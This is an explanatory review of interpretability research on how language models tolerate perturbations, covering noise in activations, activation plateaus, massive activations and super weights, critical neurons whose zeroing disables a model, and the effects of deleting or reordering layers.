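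The loss of accuracy at η = 0.2 can be too small to detect. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on GSM8K in a single noisy run and 71.0% in a normal one, a difference that could easily be chance. With voting across five runs, it scored 76.4% without noise, 78.2% at η = 0.2 and 77.8% at η = 0.5. Voting can hide damage to individual runs, so the 77.8% doesn't show that a single run would stay as accurate at η = 0.5.

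Jerge and Evans interpret the S-shape as a possible phase transition, in which the model tolerates noise up to a critical level and then fails. The fit alone is weak evidence for this. Accuracy can't fall much below chance, so any steady decline from normal accuracy to chance will look roughly S-shaped on a logarithmic scale. A smooth average could also come from many questions that each fail at a different noise level.

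Their voting results suggest that questions differ in this way. With η = 0.2, all five runs of Qwen2.5-7B agreed on 514 GSM8K questions and were right on 91% of them. On the 54 questions where at most two runs agreed, with no tie between pairs, the most common answer was right only 43% of the time. Voting also helped without noise, which suggests that the runs already differed, so noise may not be the only cause of the disagreement. Stable answers can also be wrong. When all five runs of gpt-oss-20B agreed on an MMLU question, they were right only 39% of the time.

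The tolerance of 0.2 applies to one activation at the start of the reasoning process. The model could still access the original prompt through its attention heads. Noise of the same relative size at every layer and token could do much more harm, because each layer would add new errors to those it received. The method also affected models differently. In gpt-oss-20B, feeding back the final-layer activation produced unusable text even without noise, so Jerge and Evans used the first layer's activation instead.

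Accuracy doesn't capture every change in behaviour either. At some noise levels, models began to mix Chinese into their answers to English questions, and sometimes correctly answered a question they had got wrong in English. Fornasiere and colleagues found that as they increased dropout or noise, five models reported being perturbed more and more often, following S-shaped curves, while three others gave less regular results.

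### Activation plateaus and stable regions

Part of this tolerance may come from how later layers respond to small changes. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran GPT-2 small on ten-token passages of web text. They rotated the last token's activation after the first layer in random directions, keeping its length constant, and measured the KL divergence of the output. The divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, a relative size of 0.68.

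Heimersheim and Mendel use the term "activation plateau" for the region around a real activation where the output barely changes. They then repeated the test from random points, drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. From these points the output began to change immediately, which shows that the model isn't equally insensitive everywhere.

Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether artificial activations built from realistic parts also have plateaus. They added together directions from a sparse autoencoder, matching how often each feature normally occurs. A second version also matched the angles between features. Across 1,000 perturbations of each type, real activations had flatter plateaus than either kind of artificial activation or random points. How features combine in real text therefore seems to matter, beyond which features are present.

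Janiak and colleagues tested activations between two real ones. They ran a model on prompts A and B, then replaced A's last-token activation after the first layer with a mixture, A + t(B − A), raising t from 0 to 1. For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in", the output stayed almost constant, changed abruptly near the middle and then stayed almost constant again. For prompts that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was close to linear.

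They conclude that activation space contains stable regions, where the output hardly changes, separated by sharp boundaries. Similar prompts probably share a region. The model's internal computation still varies within a region. Between dissimilar prompts, hundreds or thousands of MLP gate values switched sign, while the output appeared to cross only one boundary.

Stable regions seem to result from training. Janiak and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They found that models with random weights responded almost linearly, and that the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models. They reported similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not for Gemma. Later experiments did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception may not cover the whole Gemma family. In Qwen2-1.5B the jump was smoother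 when they changed the activation after the seventh layer, which leaves fewer layers to dampen the change.

### Error correction and sensitive directions

One explanation for plateaus comes from superposition, the theory that models represent more features than their activations have dimensions. Their directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so each active feature also produces a small false signal for others. To compute with these features, the model has to suppress small signals and keep large ones.

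Suppose a model ignores any feature signal below 0.3. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions gives each a signal of 0.1, all of which the model ignores. A perturbation of the same length along one direction gives a signal of 1, which is above the threshold. Random noise should therefore have little effect until it is large, while a change along a single feature should have an effect at a much smaller size.

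Heimersheim and Mendel tested this prediction by moving real activations towards other real activations, which should change relatively few features, and towards random points. The output changed after a shorter distance when the move was towards real activations. Giglemiani and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 perturbations of each kind. The output changed most steeply after an average distance of 20.6 (η of about 0.37) towards real activations and 26.2 (η of about 0.47) towards random points.

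However, the difference could come from the choice of random directions. Heimersheim and Mendel had already found that purely random directions affect the output much less than those that match the covariance of real activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) then introduced a better baseline. Compared with this baseline, the effect on the output of sparse autoencoders' reconstruction errors no longer seemed unusually large. Heimersheim later added a note to the original report that such baseline effects might explain most of the difference between real and random directions. Giglemiani and colleagues repeated the original experiment with the same kind of random points, so their results don't remove this doubt. The doubt doesn't affect the plateaus themselves.

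Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, designed a test that depends less on a random baseline. They compared candidate feature directions with mixtures of two such directions. For example, they found a candidate direction for gender by averaging the difference in activations between sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For each direction and each mixture, they rotated activations in an early layer towards it and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the model crossed a threshold.

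Their model of the response is

R(v) = F(w₁|f₁ · v|ᵖ + w₂|f₂ · v|ᵖ)

where v is the perturbation, f₁ and f₂ are the two directions, w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them, and F is a function that turns the sum into a response. If p = 2 and the sensitivities are equal, only the length of v matters, and a mixture crosses the threshold as easily as a pure direction. If p is above 2, the model responds more to a change concentrated on one direction, as error correction specific to features would predict.

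| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| contrasts between concepts | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| most active sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| directions optimised for a large effect | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| directions of greatest variance | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

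The result for concept contrasts held in five other models. It also held when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the layer, the threshold, the source of the text and the measure of response. As they rotated the directions away from the contrasts, p fell steadily to about 2. In a small artificial network whose true features they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4, but it dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were moderately misaligned. The values in real models might therefore be low because the candidate directions only approximate the true features.

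The measured effect is small. If the model is equally sensitive to both directions, an even mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a perturbation along one of them to cross the threshold. For p = 2.42, that is only 6% larger. The choice of direction matters far more. Measured by KL divergence, the most responsive directions had up to 70 times the effect of the least responsive. Relative size alone is therefore a poor guide to a perturbation's effect, even within one layer of one model.

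A p above 2 doesn't prove that a direction is a feature, either. In preliminary searches for directions with the highest p, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They also note that plateaus might have causes other than error correction, such as general robustness learned in training or a tendency of later layers to move unusual activations back towards normal ones.

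Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, favour a similar explanation, in which a model's layers funnel perturbed activations towards regions that produce coherent text. They found separate basins for particular features along steering directions, and steering moved activations from one basin to another. The model was much more likely to produce words in another language when they adjusted the steering vector's strength so that activations crossed into that language's basin than when they kept the strength fixed. A fixed strength might leave some activations short of the boundary.

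### Capability loss as distance from normal activations

If later layers can correct only moderate deviations, larger ones should damage a model's general abilities. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a formula. They study steering vectors and small weight changes, each of which moves an activation by mΔh, where m is the strength and Δh is the change at strength 1.

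Xu and colleagues separate two effects, preference and utility. Preference is how strongly a model favours text that expresses a concept over matching text that expresses its opposite, such as a positive restaurant review over a negative one. Utility is the total probability the model gives to both texts, since either would be a sensible response. They express both effects as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability to the probability of the alternative.

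The account has two main assumptions:

- When a model handles an input well, its activation at a given layer lies on or near a region with far fewer dimensions than the whole activation space. This region is called a manifold.
- The rest of the model processes an activation less reliably the further it lies from the manifold. Stronger interventions move activations further away on average, and this causes most of the loss of capability.

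Xu and colleagues describe the remaining reliability with a function D that is at most 1:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−q)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the activation meets the manifold, L sets how far the activation can move before reliability drops, and q sets how quickly reliability then falls. These values can differ between positive and negative m. Utility is βD(m) + b and preference is (km + c)D(m) + b′, where β, b, k, c and b′ are constants. The formula assumes that the steering direction has almost no direct effect on utility, so steering changes utility only through D.

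For example, with m₀ = 0, L = 4 and q = 1, D falls from 1 at m = 0 to 0.8 at m = 1, 0.5 at m = 2 and 0.2 at m = 4. If k = 1 and c = 0, the shift in preference is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8 at those last three strengths. The intended effect therefore peaks at m = 2 and then shrinks, which is one reason steering has a limited range of useful strengths. Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in Qwen3-8B-Base, where a dose of 30 raised the probability of the right answer by 0.038 and a dose of 100 raised it by only 0.003.

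Xu and colleagues fitted the formulas to results from Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on tasks about psychopathy, power-seeking and a set of general concepts. R² was between 0.96 and 0.99 for utility and between 0.83 and 0.99 for preference. These are close fits, but the utility formula has up to eight adjustable parameters: three on each side of zero, plus β and b. Many other formulas with a peak near zero might fit equally well. Xu and colleagues also infer the distance between an activation and the manifold from the loss of utility that this distance is supposed to explain, instead of measuring it directly. They acknowledge that very large or diverse models may not have such a well-structured manifold.

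The account could plausibly extend to zeroing, scaling and noise, which can also produce activations that ordinary text never does. But a useful measure of distance would have to ignore changes that normalisation removes, since doubling the residual stream moves it a long way without changing the next block's input. The measure would also have to account for direction, because equally large perturbations can have very different effects.

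Keeping activations close to normal doesn't guarantee that you preserve a model's abilities. Resample ablation uses values that the model does produce, yet it did more damage than zeroing in Mistral 7B. However, a vector that mixes values from different inputs may still be unusual.

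## Can zeroing a handful of neurons disable a model?

Zeroing a few neurons can disable many language models, but only if they are the right ones. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) zeroed ten randomly chosen units in the MLP blocks of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Over 100 random draws, average perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 18.16 to 18.18. Zeroing three units found by a targeted search raised it to 1.7 million. The most likely explanation is that the rest of the model depends on a few enormous activations.

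### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation in the residual stream as massive if its magnitude is over 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. For a short sentence, the stream in LLaMA2-7B has about 40,000 activations at each layer, of which at most four are massive. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. The massive activations are always in the same two entries of the stream, and they occur only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token. In Mixtral-8x7B they also occur at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

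These spikes appear suddenly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them to one or two early blocks, mainly MLP blocks. The spikes persist through the middle layers because later blocks only add to the stream, and the values that the middle layers add to the same entries are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. One or a few late blocks then add values of the opposite sign, which cancel the spikes before the output.

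The spikes hardly depend on the text. Across 100 passages, the largest spike in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the spikes with fixed values in the layer where they first appear, to test whether the model uses them as constants.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Mean accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
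| LLaMA2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to their means | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of activations of about median size caused no loss of performance, so the number of zeroed activations can't explain the collapse. Lost information can't explain it either, since setting the spikes to their means removes just as much information without causing it. Practically all the damage is what Li and Janson call spoofing. The spikes act as a bias, a constant that later layers depend on.

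### How a spike at one token affects the others

Normalisation explains part of the damage. Suppose a token's residual stream has 4,096 entries, two of which are 2,600 and 1,500 while the rest are 0.2. Its root mean square is 46.9, so RMSNorm (ignoring its learned constants) turns the two large entries into 55 and 32 and the others into 0.004. Zeroing both large entries lowers the root mean square to 0.2, so RMSNorm now turns the others into 1, about 235 times their previous normalised value.

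The damage spreads to other tokens through attention. With the spikes in place, the first token's normalised vector is nearly the same for every text. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention heads give this token a slightly positive score before the softmax, while many other tokens get negative scores. The first token, called an attention sink, therefore receives most of the attention, although it has little to do with the meaning of the text. Its contribution to the heads' output is almost constant, so it acts as a second bias, added to the output of the attention blocks.

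Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, weakened an attention sink by changing a single number in the input to the MLP block that creates the massive activations. In Llama-3.2-1B this number averages 8.8 at the first token, and in the example they show, every other input was below 2 in magnitude. When they set it to −7.5 or less, the massive activations disappeared and the first token's share of attention in the next block fell from 0.89 to 0.46. The share stayed near 0.89 at any value of −2.5 or more, a range that includes zero, so zeroing this number would have left the sink intact.

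### Some models tolerate losing the spikes

The first experiment covered only two models from one family. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated it on a much wider range, with a marker for the beginning of the text in place. These are some of their results for perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Original | Massive activations set to zero |
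|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.6 × 10⁷ |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

Setting the activations to their means did almost no harm in any model. Zeroing them also had little effect in GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B, which have ordinary MLPs instead of gated ones. But the type of MLP alone doesn't explain the difference, because zeroing badly damaged Falcon-7B, which has an ordinary MLP, and not Gemma-3-12B, which has a gated one. Size alone doesn't explain it either, because zeroing harmed the 4B version of Gemma 3 but barely affected the 1B and 12B versions.

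Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would collapse. Models whose spikes rise quickly in the first layers, stay level and fall quickly at the end tended to degrade more, but Gemma-7B degraded the most and doesn't follow this pattern.

Weakening the spikes' influence might even help. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the spikes to a single layer in each model they examined. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7, where the normalisation before the MLP block enlarges the first token's vector more than the other tokens' vectors, and the MLP block then amplifies it much further. From that layer on, the vector points in nearly the same direction for every input, which Shi and colleagues argue makes attention less responsive to the text.

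Their remedy is to zero the entries of the attention blocks' input that RMSNorm's learned constants amplify most. This leaves the spikes in the residual stream. Without further training, the zeroing raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's scores on five benchmarks by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. The largest gain was ten more correct answers on a set of 1,172 science questions. This is weak evidence of an improvement, but it shows that a model can tolerate some weakening of the effect.

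Models seem to learn to depend on the spikes during training. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained models with an explicit bias in each attention head, and these models didn't develop massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that changing the normalisation can suppress the spikes without making a model worse at predicting text. Zeroing the spikes is still unsafe in a model that already relies on them.

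### Super weights

A single parameter can cause most of a spike. If a neuron's activation and one of its output weights are both unusually large, their product dominates the corresponding entry of the MLP block's output. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, call such a weight a super weight. They find it by running the model on one prompt and looking for an MLP block with a spike in both its neuron activations and its output. The positions of these two spikes give the weight's column and row, respectively.

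Most of the models examined had at most three super weights, and none was found to have more than six. An experiment on Llama-7B compared zeroing its one super weight with zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which are larger than the super weight.

| Llama-7B | Mean accuracy on seven benchmarks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| original | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other weights zeroed | 69.22% | 6.08 |
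| super weight zeroed | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| super weight zeroed, spike restored | 50.09% | 721 |

Zeroing the super weight made the spike 75% smaller. Restoring the spike by hand recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also matter in other ways, perhaps through its effect on other tokens. Without the super weight, the model shifted probability towards common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, but the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

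Zeroing a neuron also removes the contribution of any super weight that belongs to it. In Llama-2-7B, the super weight connects neuron 7890 in the second layer to entry 2533 of the stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in that entry and one other. Mao and colleagues started from the input to the same block and also identified neuron 7890 as one of two neurons that produce the spikes.

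Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) tested ten models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. For five of the models, they used published super weight positions, and zeroing between one and six weights ruined text prediction. Perplexity rose from 13 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B, for instance, and to infinity in Mistral-7B. In the other five, zeroing the two largest weights had no measurable effect, so large size alone doesn't identify a super weight.

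They also conclude that super weights aren't universal, but their experiment doesn't establish this, because their method may have missed the right weights in those five models. One of the five was Llama-3.2-1B, whose perplexity rose from 9 to 6,249 when Owen and colleagues zeroed its massive activations.

Better evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models, which contain many MLP networks called experts. In the company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) searched several of these models for activation spikes and zeroed the weights that seemed to cause them. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text. Its three super weights lie in three experts that earlier work had found to be essential. Even this search might have missed some weights, because spikes remained in other models after the candidate weights were zeroed.

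### Searching for critical neurons

Qin and colleagues looked for critical neurons by measuring how strongly they respond to noise. Their method has two stages:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of a 30-token text, 100 times over, and rank neurons by the average change in their activations.
2. Zero the neurons in that order, one more each time, until the text's perplexity has risen at least tenfold.

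They use "neuron" broadly, to include the outputs of attention blocks and of each matrix in an MLP block. Most of the critical neurons are outputs of the MLP's output matrix, so they appear to be entries in the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. The critical neurons are mainly in the first and last layers.

In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the search stopped at 3 to 45 neurons. Gemma-7B had the largest rise in perplexity, from 10 to 6 × 10²¹ after three neurons were zeroed. In Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, zeroing three neurons raised perplexity from 10 to about 22,000. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was far more robust. Raising its perplexity from 7 to 101 required zeroing 45 neurons, and when Qin and colleagues required a hundredfold rise on the search text, even zeroing 1,000 neurons did not produce it.

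For a given model, the search found the same neurons with any text of at least ten tokens. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, it found the same three neurons with each of 16 passages in five languages. Zeroing the neurons found in one version of a model also disabled other versions that had been trained differently.

Zeroing the critical neurons together does far more damage than zeroing them individually. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has four critical neurons and a normal perplexity of 17.9. Zeroing any one of them gave a perplexity of at most 18.5, and zeroing any three gave at most 24.9, but zeroing all four gave 1.6 million. Testing neurons one at a time would therefore have missed this effect. If these neurons carry the spikes, normalisation could explain the pattern. In the example with spikes of 2,600 and 1,500, zeroing only the larger spike leaves the other entries at 0.009 after normalisation,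 which is still tiny compared with the remaining spike.

The position of the critical neurons suggests that they produce the massive activations, but this isn't certain. Those in the last layers might cancel the spikes. But zeroing up to 1,000 neurons, ranked by activation size, did much less damage than Qin and colleagues' method, which is surprising if the critical neurons have the largest activations. Qin and colleagues also argue that these neurons aren't merely outliers of scale, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision, but this result rules out only rounding errors, not massive activations.

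Three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters each scored exactly zero on all seven benchmarks after the zeroing, and wrote only repeated symbols or garbled text. These scores don't show that the models had lost all their knowledge, because the scoring required readable answers, in some cases in an exact format. Tests that instead compare the probabilities of the possible answers show that some ability can survive. Qwen3-MoE still did better than guessing on multiple-choice questions when it could no longer write coherently. OLMo-7B answered 60.5% of simple science questions correctly, down from 73.3% before the zeroing, despite a perplexity of 42,024.

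### Zeroing does more harm than larger changes

Qin and colleagues also multiplied the critical neurons' activations by factors α other than zero. In this table, the relative size η = |α − 1| measures the change to these activations only.

| Scaling factor α | Relative size η | Perplexity, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Perplexity, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0 | 5.54 | 7.97 |
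| 0.8 | 0.2 | 5.52 | 7.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 1 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 2 | 25.8 | 126 |
| 5 | 4 | 1,296 | 12.5 |
| −5 | 6 | 189 | 401 |

Zeroing was the most harmful setting in both models, although three other settings changed the activations more. Halving the activations did little damage, but reducing them to 30% was disastrous. The super weight result for Llama-7B is consistent with this, since removing that weight left the spike at about 25% of its normal size.

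Reversing the sign of the activations did far less harm than zeroing them. This would make sense if the critical neurons mainly serve to make one token's vector very long. In the earlier example, reversing both spikes leaves the root mean square at 46.9 and the other entries at 0.004, whereas zeroing them makes those entries 235 times larger. Qin and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Amplification is also risky, as the result for Llama at α = 5 shows. The effect may depend on how strong the amplification is, because Yu and colleagues found that moderately amplifying super weights slightly improved accuracy.

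### Checking a set of neurons before zeroing it

The number of neurons zeroed is a poor guide to how much damage a model will suffer. Zeroing three could destroy a model that would hardly be affected by losing a thousand others. This matters for experiments on behaviour, because a model that produces only repeated symbols will also stop producing toxic text or false statements. If the chosen set happens to include the critical neurons, a general collapse could be mistaken for precise control of one behaviour.

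Researchers can look for neurons that might disable a model when zeroed by recording the largest activations in each block's output and tracing them back to individual neurons. One prompt may not be enough, since Wesel found spikes that appeared with a demonstration prompt but disappeared in the average over 100 varied prompts. The search still takes little compute. When Subramanian and colleagues ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 passages, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes every time, and the list of candidates stopped changing after about 100 passages.

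The neurons also need to be tested as a set, because zeroing any one critical neuron alone can seem harmless. If zeroing the set raises perplexity enormously but setting the same activations to their means leaves it normal, zeroing has probably removed a constant the model depends on, not information about the text.

Matched random controls also need repeating. When Qin and colleagues zeroed 1,000 random units in one of the MLP matrices of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, perplexity rose from 18 to an average of 113 over 100 draws, with a standard deviation of 191. Some draws must have done far more harm than others, so comparison with a single random set could make a chosen set look unusually safe or damaging.

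## What happens when whole attention heads or layers are removed?

Removing a middle layer usually does far less harm than zeroing a few critical neurons, even though it removes thousands of neurons and every attention head in that layer. This is mainly because layers only add to the residual stream. If a layer turns the stream x into x + g(x), removing it sets g(x) to zero and the next layer receives x. In a network without this addition, zeroing a layer's output would leave later layers with no information about the input.

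Two layers turn x into x + g₁(x) + g₂(x + g₁(x)). If both were linear, this would equal

x + g₁(x) + g₂(x) + g₂(g₁(x))

Each of the four terms is a route through the network that passes through neither layer, only the first, only the second, or both. Removing one layer breaks two of the routes and leaves two intact. A network of 32 layers has about 4.3 billion routes, and removing one layer still leaves half of them intact. Real layers aren't linear, so this is only an approximation. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, suggest that training turns such routes into an ensemble of shallow sub-networks, none of which is indispensable.

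### Deleting, skipping and reordering layers

Lad and colleagues tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on a million tokens of text. They deleted each layer in turn by zeroing its output and, in a separate test, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the altered models had the same top prediction as the original for 72–95% of tokens, including tokens where both were wrong.

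The range evidently leaves out the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic and made the model spread its probability over many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, so without it, later layers receive vectors unlike those they received in training. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in Pythia but not in GPT-2. Among the layers in between, swapping two did less damage than deleting one. Models with more layers were more robust, and GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, perhaps because GPT-2 was trained with dropout and has smaller layers.

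Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, found a similar division in Llama2. They compared the stream after different layers using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The stream was similar after all the middle layers, but differed after the first few and the last one or two. Skipping a few middle layers lowered benchmark scores only gradually.

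Middle layers can do different work even when their streams are similar. When Sun, Pickett and colleagues replaced a run of middle layers with copies of the centre layer, scores quickly fell to the level of guessing, much lower than when the same layers were skipped. Both changes leave terms out of the sum, but copying also adds terms that don't belong there. Running the middle layers in reverse order, in random order or in parallel did less damage than skipping them, so layers can still contribute when their input comes from a different layer than usual.

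How much accuracy drops when a layer is removed depends heavily on the layer. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, removed single layers from GPT-2 Medium, whose 24 layers are numbered from 0. Removing layer 5 lowered mean accuracy on six benchmarks by 1.6 percentage points (to 96.6% of the original), while removing layer 0 lowered it by 18.0 points (to 62.5% of the original).

Garcia found that removing layer 17 of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 2.5%, while removing layer 6 raised it by 73.9%. Layer 6 might be where this model's massive activations arise, since Shi and colleagues traced them to layer 7 in the smaller Qwen3-4B. Garcia did not test this.

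Removing several layers together can also raise perplexity by more than the sum of their separate effects. Removing layers 5, 13 and 15 of GPT-2 Medium together raised it by 22.3%, while the increases from removing each one alone add up to 17.0%. The effect was stronger for layers 2 and 3, which a method that ranked layers one at a time rated the least important. Removing layer 3 alone raised perplexity by only 5.3%, but removing both raised it by 63.2%.

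### Why deletion and swapping can disagree

Deleting a layer tests how much it contributes, while swapping two layers tests whether their order matters. Running layer 1 before layer 2 gives x + g₁(x) + g₂(x + g₁(x)), and the opposite order gives x + g₂(x) + g₁(x + g₂(x)). If neither layer's output depends much on the other's, both results are close to x + g₁(x) + g₂(x). For example, if layer 1 always adds (3, 0) and layer 2 always adds (0, 3), together they add (3, 3) in either order, but deleting either one removes half of that total.

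Garcia used swapping to choose which layers to delete, and compared this with a replacement test, which copies one layer's weights over another's. The table shows how much perplexity rose after removing three layers, depending on how they were chosen.

| How the three layers were chosen | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| little change when swapped | +10.2% | +40.3% |
| little change when one replaces another | +48.1% | +39.1% |
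| estimated cost of deletion, updated after each removal | +11.2% | +28.3% |
| one random set | +17.2% | +40.4% |

Swapping layers predicted well which ones Qwen3-8B could do without, but in Llama-3.1-8B it did no better than the random set. Llama's most interchangeable pair was layers 25 and 26. Swapping them changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.001, so their order hardly mattered. But removing them along with layer 24 raised perplexity by 40.3%, because the model still needed their contributions.

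Swapping two layers can also cause a larger error than deleting one, if one layer corrects the other. Suppose layer 1 adds a vector v and layer 2 removes 60% of any v in the residual stream, leaving 0.4v. Deleting layer 1 leaves no v, an error of 0.4v. If the layers are swapped, there is no v for layer 2 to remove, and layer 1 then adds v in full, an error of 0.6v.

Such corrections are common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. It averaged about −0.2 in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 and fell as low as −0.4, so each layer partly reversed what the previous one had added. This pattern emerged during training. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution also changed the next layer's correction.

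This kind of correction makes removing a layer less harmful, since the next layer would have reversed part of its contribution anyway. But it can't be the only reason that models tolerate deletion, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find such correction in GPT-2, which was especially robust in Lad and colleagues' tests.

### What easy benchmarks miss

After losing five of its 36 layers, Qwen3-8B kept 80.7% of its original accuracy on the four benchmarks that Garcia used, but its perplexity rose by at least 45%. Three of the benchmarks only require a choice between given answers. The fourth, LAMBADA, requires the exact last word of a passage, and the model kept only 74.9% of its accuracy there after losing a single layer. A percentage of original accuracy can also look high because it includes lucky guesses. If a model scores 70% on a test with two options per question, a version that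 only guesses will keep 71% of that score.

Removing a layer lowers scores much more on tests of multi-step reasoning. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) zeroed single layers in versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The largest drops were 10–30% on questions about facts, but 60–80% on mathematics. The difference is smaller when the mathematics is multiple-choice. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), removing an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on such a test by at most 6 percentage points.

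Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from models in the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Removing certain layers sharply lowered scores on school mathematics and programming problems, but the models still summarised news articles about as well as before. The sensitive layers differed between models and tasks.

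They then looked for the cause. Pruned models often repeat themselves, but near the sharpest drops, Qwen and Llama still wrote largely fluent text. They made errors in basic operations instead. One pruned model set up a word problem correctly and then calculated 32 × 6 as 364. On 200 short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, removing a layer near the middle of Llama substantially lowered the probability of the right digit, even though the model had to produce only one token. Without layer 23, Qwen left many more brackets unmatched in its code.

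Retraining restored some abilities more than others. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B, which cut its score on the mathematics problems from 79.3% to 0.9%. Fine-tuning the model on similar problems, with solutions written by the original model, raised the score to only 51.5%. Qwen-2.5-7B's score fell from 89.4% to 2.1%, then rose to 65.2% after fine-tuning. More general fine-tuning returned the Llama model to about 90% of its original scores on multiple-choice tests, but to only 63% on tests that required it to write solutions.

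Long reasoning can fail after even fewer deletions. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems whose solutions can run to thousands of tokens. With one layer removed, accuracy collapsed in one comparison, but in another the model still did better when it had more tokens to reason with. With two or three layers removed, accuracy fell sharply and extra reasoning hardly helped. Scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell only gradually.

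Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it contained the same long sequence at least ten times. The share of looping answers from Qwen3-8B rose from 0.1 to 0.4 after one deletion and to 1.0 after two. Fine-tuning almost eliminated the loops but did not restore the original accuracy, so looping didn't account for all of the lost accuracy. Sampling more answers to each question didn't fully restore it either.

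Easy benchmarks hide much of the loss of ability, because a model can pick the right option without being able to work out the answer. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that models pruned by other methods could also select a correct answer but not generate it.

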